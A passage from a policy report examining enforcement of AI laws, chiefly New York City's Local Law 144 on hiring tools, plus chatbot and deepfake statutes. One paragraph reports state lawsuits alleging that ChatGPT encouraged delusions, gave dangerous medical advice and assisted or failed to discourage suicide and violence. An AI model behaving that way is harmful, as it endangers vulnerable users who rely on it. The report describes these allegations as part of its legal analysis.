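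The delay also postpones the best test of the de facto effect. Until December 2027, a company can sell hiring software in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, so it has less reason to meet them in other countries. Companies that have already built compliance procedures may keep them, but others can wait to see whether the EU changes the rules again.

South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules will, so other governments may learn about this kind of law from Korea first. Amazon's cloud business already presents Korea's first year, which emphasized guidance over punishment, as a reference for regulators elsewhere, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. Amazon has an interest in lighter enforcement, but a government that doubts its own capacity may also find Korea's version easier to copy than the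 EU's.

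## Whether the copied laws are enforced

South Korea is delaying penalties under its AI law for at least a year. American legislators seldom promise companies such a grace period, but the oldest US laws on AI hiring tools have still produced few public cases. These laws may be symbolic, meaning that they state a norm but officials seldom apply them and they change little conduct. The lack of cases could also mean that companies are obeying the laws.

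### What counts as evidence

The clearest evidence that a copied law is enforced is action by the agency in charge, such as a fine, a settlement or a lawsuit. Counting these can miss quieter enforcement. New York City's consumer agency may begin with a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A company that complies at that stage may never appear in court records. Private suits leave a public record, but only some laws allow them.

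Compliance audits, in which outsiders check a sample of companies, can find violations that nobody has complained about. Changes in how companies behave matter most, because they are what legislators wanted, but they are also the hardest to link to a particular law. A company may have changed its software for business reasons or to meet another state's law.

A law that has not started can't supply any of this evidence, and many of the copied laws are still in that position.

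| Law | Start | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law on AI in video interviews | Enacted 2019 | Not stated |
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | City agency |
| New York companion chatbot law | November 2025 | Attorney general |
| California SB 243, on chatbots | January 2026 | People whom a violation injures |
| Illinois HB 3773, on AI in employment | January 2026 | State human-rights agencies, then the people affected |
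| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Attorney general |
| Nebraska LB 525, on chatbots | July 2027 | Attorney general |
| Connecticut SB 5, on employment decisions | October 2027 | Attorney general |

Colorado's original AI Act never took effect, so its lack of cases is not evidence of weak enforcement. Even without the pause caused by xAI's lawsuit, the replacement law's 60-day period for fixing violations makes a first case unlikely before March 2027. Lowenstein Sandler (2026) notes an exception for known or repeated violations, which the attorney general could pursue sooner.

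### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 has the best-documented record of any American law on hiring software. The City Council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

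The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups succeed. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the success rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, although it might be breaking federal law.

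Enforcement depends heavily on which tools the law covers. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors. Unlike the "controlling factor" test in Workday's draft, this test depends on how the employer uses the tool, so two employers with identical software can have different duties.

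In the earlier example of 500 ranked applicants, the employer could say that the recruiter's judgment counted for more than the ranking. The law has no formal procedure for challenging that claim.

The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and the fines can accumulate daily. At the higher rate, one continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

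### What employers posted

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked employers' compliance in October and November 2023. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then verified the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
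|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both documents, but this doesn't show that the other 380 broke the law. If an outsider finds no audit, the employer may be ignoring the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Because of this ambiguity, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

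The researchers also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Most didn't reply, so this is weak evidence about employers in general, but it shows how easily employers can decide the law doesn't cover them.

The sample also shows little about warehouses or restaurants, because most of the employers in it had hired Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

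Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. The tools may have treated most groups similarly, but employers may also have published only the favourable results. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Employers have a clear motive to withhold a bad result, because posting it could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination suit, which may cost far more than the city's fine.

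Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier results.

Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. In the example with 200 applicants, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's success rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. That is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

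New York City's law on AI hiring tools has changed some employers' conduct even without fines. The city had received no complaints and taken no enforcement action by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). But Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, said some employers had stopped using AI in hiring because of the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city.

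These are only a few accounts, and they don't show whether applicants benefited. Schulman's clients worried that older methods, such as alumni networks and word of mouth, would bring in a less diverse group of candidates.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller's office audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called it "ineffective".

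State auditors tested how New York City handled complaints under Local Law 144 by calling 311, the city's public hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

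The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where the department had found one problem. Several of these may concern the same company, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. All 32 came from lists of companies that had already published audits, so the department had checked only employers that accepted that the law applied to them, and not those that had posted nothing.

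In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

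Sources also disagree about the department's legal powers. Wright and colleagues write that the law doesn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The department defended itself by citing limited resources, so a lack of legal power was probably not the main obstacle.

The department has since become much more active, though mostly on other subjects. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became its commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food-delivery platforms and a judgment against an employment agency that included over $2.2 million in penalties. None of the actions it describes enforced Local Law 144.

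That could change. In the autumn Levine set out a strategy on AI that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale reported in November that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its priorities. The firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

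### Bills modelled on Local Law 144

Legislators began copying New York City's Local Law 144 before it took effect. In March 2023, DLA Piper (2023) noted that a New York State bill, A567, largely tracked the city's law but called the bias audit a "disparate impact analysis". Two New Jersey bills and another New York State bill also followed the city's law in early 2024, according to Proskauer's *New York and New Jersey Legislatures Introduce Bills That Seek to Regulate* (2024).

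The official summary in BillTrack50's *NJ S2964* (2024) describes New Jersey's bill as "modeled after" the city's rules, but the bill's definition is different. It covers systems that automatically filter candidates to establish a preferred one, and the summary mentions no test of how much weight the employer gives the result. The bill died in committee in January 2026, so it has no enforcement record to compare with the city's.

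Other sponsors tried to correct New York City's bias audit law. Some New York State bills would cover tools even when a human plays the main part in the decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC's AI Bias Audit Law*. They would also let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. This is diffusion by learning, since the sponsors kept the city's idea but changed the parts that had worked badly. The right to sue probably made the bills harder to pass.

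### Two Illinois laws

In 2019, Illinois passed one of the first laws on AI in hiring. It requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants, explain how the AI works and get consent. LexBlog's *Illinois Enacts AI Interview Law Amid an International Trend Toward Regulation* (2019) pointed out that the law did not say how applicants could enforce it. Maryland followed in 2020 with a similar law that has the same main weakness. Neither law expressly says who may sue over a violation, according to MultiState's *Employment & AI*.

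Employers in Illinois that rely solely on AI to choose who gets an in-person interview must also report applicants' demographic data to the state each year. Lawyers at Jones Walker write in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) that employers often overlook this duty, but they give no figures for how often this happens.

By contrast, people have filed more than 1,500 cases under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). The act regulates how companies collect and use data such as face scans and voiceprints. It lets people sue, and courts can award them $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

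The right to sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act led to little litigation in the law's first decade. Filings surged after the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people could sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. California's chatbot law requires an injury, so its private right of action could be harder to use than the Illinois one has been since 2019.

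Private suits can also produce very large liabilities. The Illinois court later ruled that every scan was a separate violation. A worker whose employer negligently collected their fingerprint four times a day for 250 days could have claimed $1,000 for each of 1,000 scans, or $1 million. The legislature changed the Act in 2024 to limit that worker's recovery to $1,000, and a federal appeals court has since applied the limit to cases that were already pending.

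The number of cases shows that people use the Act, but not how well companies now protect biometric data. To measure that, researchers would have to compare companies' practices in Illinois with those in states where people can't sue.

An unused law can also come into use much later. Illinois's genetic-privacy law, passed a decade before its biometric one, was largely unused until 2023. People have since filed more than 100 class actions under it, many of them against employers that allegedly asked applicants about family medical history. A video interview law that gives people no clear way to sue is less likely to come into use this way.

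Illinois gave its newer law on AI in employment, HB 3773, much stronger enforcement. The law, in force since January 2026, forbids uses of AI that result in discrimination and requires employers to notify applicants and workers when they use it. Someone with a complaint goes first to the state's Department of Human Rights and can later sue for uncapped damages. Draft rules would require notice whenever AI influences or facilitates a decision, which could include software that only drafts a job advertisement.

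Some employers may respond as others did in New York City. In the Chambers and Partners guide to privacy, Seyfarth Shaw's lawyers suggested that companies consider not using AI for personnel decisions in Illinois until the rules are clearer. If employers take that advice, the law will change their conduct before its first major case.

### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

State insurance regulators have spread a common text on AI without asking legislatures to pass a new law. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted its *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* in December 2023, and roughly half the states had issued it in some form by 2025. The bulletin states that existing laws, such as those against unfair discrimination, apply when insurers use AI. Regulators who issue it expect each insurer to have a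 written programme for managing AI risks, and the bulletin lists records they may request.

Regulators already examine insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and they can ask about AI during these examinations. They don't have to wait for a complaint from someone who may not know that software set the price of a policy. An insurer also can't avoid the examination by deciding that its software only assists a human. Both features address weaknesses in Local Law 144.

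Outsiders have a harder time telling whether the bulletin works, because states generally keep examiners' working papers confidential and an insurer that corrects a problem when an examiner asks may never face a public case. The number of states that have issued the bulletin doesn't show how many examiners use it.

### Companion chatbots

The New York and California chatbot laws are too new to judge by the cases brought under them. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). In California, an injured person can claim $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

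Companies may plausibly comply with the simplest duties even without enforcement cases, because adding a notice that the chatbot is AI costs them little. Researchers could check this by talking to a chatbot in New York for three hours and seeing whether the required reminder appears.

The crisis protocols are harder to check from outside. Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish combined figures. New York's 2025 law has no such requirement. California's figures will be hard to interpret, since a high number of referrals could mean that a protocol works well or that many users are in distress.

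States have also sued over chatbots on broader grounds. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

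Florida had no companion chatbot law when it sued. The other states' central allegation, that a company misled the public about its product's safety, is a standard claim under general consumer-protection law and doesn't depend on a chatbot statute.

An attorney general who sues under general consumer law can reach conduct from before a chatbot law took effect, and doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT meets a definition of "AI companion". But the state has to show that the company's statements were misleading or its practices unfair, whereas under New York's chatbot law it could simply show that a reminder never appeared. The suits against OpenAI are therefore evidence that states can act on chatbots, but not that the copied chatbot laws are working.

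### Election deepfakes in 2026

The 2026 midterms were the first major test of most election deepfake laws, according to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*. In most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue to have it taken down, but in a few, such as Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, lists penalties ranging from small fines to prison.

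Oregon's law had its first test in a Republican congressional primary. Jonathan Lockwood, who wanted to unseat Representative Janelle Bynum, ran AI-generated advertisements against her. One showed Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. Another showed Bynum in a McDonald's uniform, handing a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room.

The secretary of state's office opened an investigation in July after a complaint, and the investigation was still open in August, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*. Lockwood could face a fine of up to $10,000. He argued that the advertisements were too outlandish for anyone to believe.

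That defence could work, because Oregon's law covers only realistic fakes and exempts satire. It is stronger for the glowing eyes than for the McDonald's uniform, which a politician could actually wear. Whatever its outcome, the investigation came too late to affect the primary, which Lockwood had already lost. Officials also have to be careful because courts have struck down the laws in California and Hawaii.

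By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, as Fortune reported that month. Videos without a disclosure did not necessarily break the law. Some of the videos ran in states without a disclosure law, and many state laws apply only in the weeks before an election or only to deceptive fakes of candidates, so a campaign may not have to disclose that it used AI to make a picture of a factory.

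To estimate how many videos broke the law, researchers would have to match each one with the state where it ran, the date and the people it showed. They could then compare the likely violations with complaints and fines.

### Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Police have used state laws on sexual deepfakes. In December 2023, Florida police arrested two boys, aged 13 and 14, for allegedly making and sharing fake nude images of classmates, Wired reported the following March. The boys faced charges under a 2022 Florida law on such images.

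Deepfake cases are easier to start than cases under Local Law 144, because the victim usually knows about the fake and can take it to the police, while a job applicant may never find out that software ranked them 400th. But deepfake prosecutions are hard to count nationally, since prosecutors can charge the same conduct as harassment or under laws on child sexual abuse material.

The removal rule in the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act also depends on victims' requests. Advocates told Axios that platforms' inconsistent handling of removals had made implementation difficult, and that they expected strong enforcement to require lawsuits. Complaints are a reason to investigate, but to count the valid requests that platforms fail to act on in time, the Federal Trade Commission would need records of when each request arrived and when the platform removed the image.

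### Three explanations for the lack of cases

New York City blamed a lack of resources for its problems enforcing Local Law 144, and Colorado has budgeted for less than half of one employee to enforce its new law. But staffing can't explain all of New York's problems. The Comptroller's staff found that the department had largely failed to use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Sending hotline calls to the right place takes few staff. The department's recent cases on delivery pay and employment agencies suggest that its priorities matter as much as its budget.

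The explanation that some clauses let companies exempt themselves has the strongest support for Local Law 144. Almost all the employers that answered Wright and colleagues said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders could not check. Some were probably right, because, as Fisher Phillips points out, employers can legitimately stay outside the law by giving human managers the main role in the decision. But such clauses don't explain why the city missed potential violations by companies that had published audits, since these companies had already accepted that the law applied to them, or at least acted as if it did.

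There may be few enforcement cases because most companies comply. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection suggested this when it said it had seen no widespread non-compliance with Local Law 144. The evidence for that law is weak, because the department seldom looked for violations and complaints often failed to reach it. Employers that stopped using automated hiring tools fit this explanation, but nobody knows how many did so. The explanation is more convincing for chatbot notices.

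With Local Law 144, the first two problems made each other worse. Employers that exempted themselves didn't have to notify applicants, so few applicants knew enough to complain, and the department had few complaints to justify more staff. A larger budget would not break this cycle unless the department also checked employers that had posted nothing.

### Do copied laws fare worse than original ones?

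Nobody appears to have measured whether copied AI laws are enforced. Studies of text reuse generally stop when a bill becomes law, while studies of compliance usually look at one law at a time. The best-documented case of weak enforcement, New York City's Local Law 144, was not copied from another law. The Illinois video interview law and Maryland's similar one both lack a clear means of enforcement, but there are no counts of violations or cases to compare.

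A copied law could work less well than the original if the legislature doesn't give an agency the money or expertise to apply it. It could also work better, because the later sponsor can close loopholes, as some New York legislators tried to do. Companies may already have created the notice that the law requires, and the agency can learn from another state's investigations.

A fair comparison of copied and original laws would need laws of similar age that impose similar duties, because an older law has had more time to produce cases. It would also have to separate the effect of copying from the effect of the enforcement clause. If a copied law that allows private suits produced more cases than an original that only an attorney general can enforce, the enforcement clause alone might explain the difference.

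Companion chatbot laws may soon allow researchers to compare methods of enforcement. Several states require nearly the same reminders but differ in who can enforce them. Once more of these laws take effect in 2027, researchers could test the same chatbots in each state, record which reminders appear, and compare the results with each state's complaints and lawsuits.
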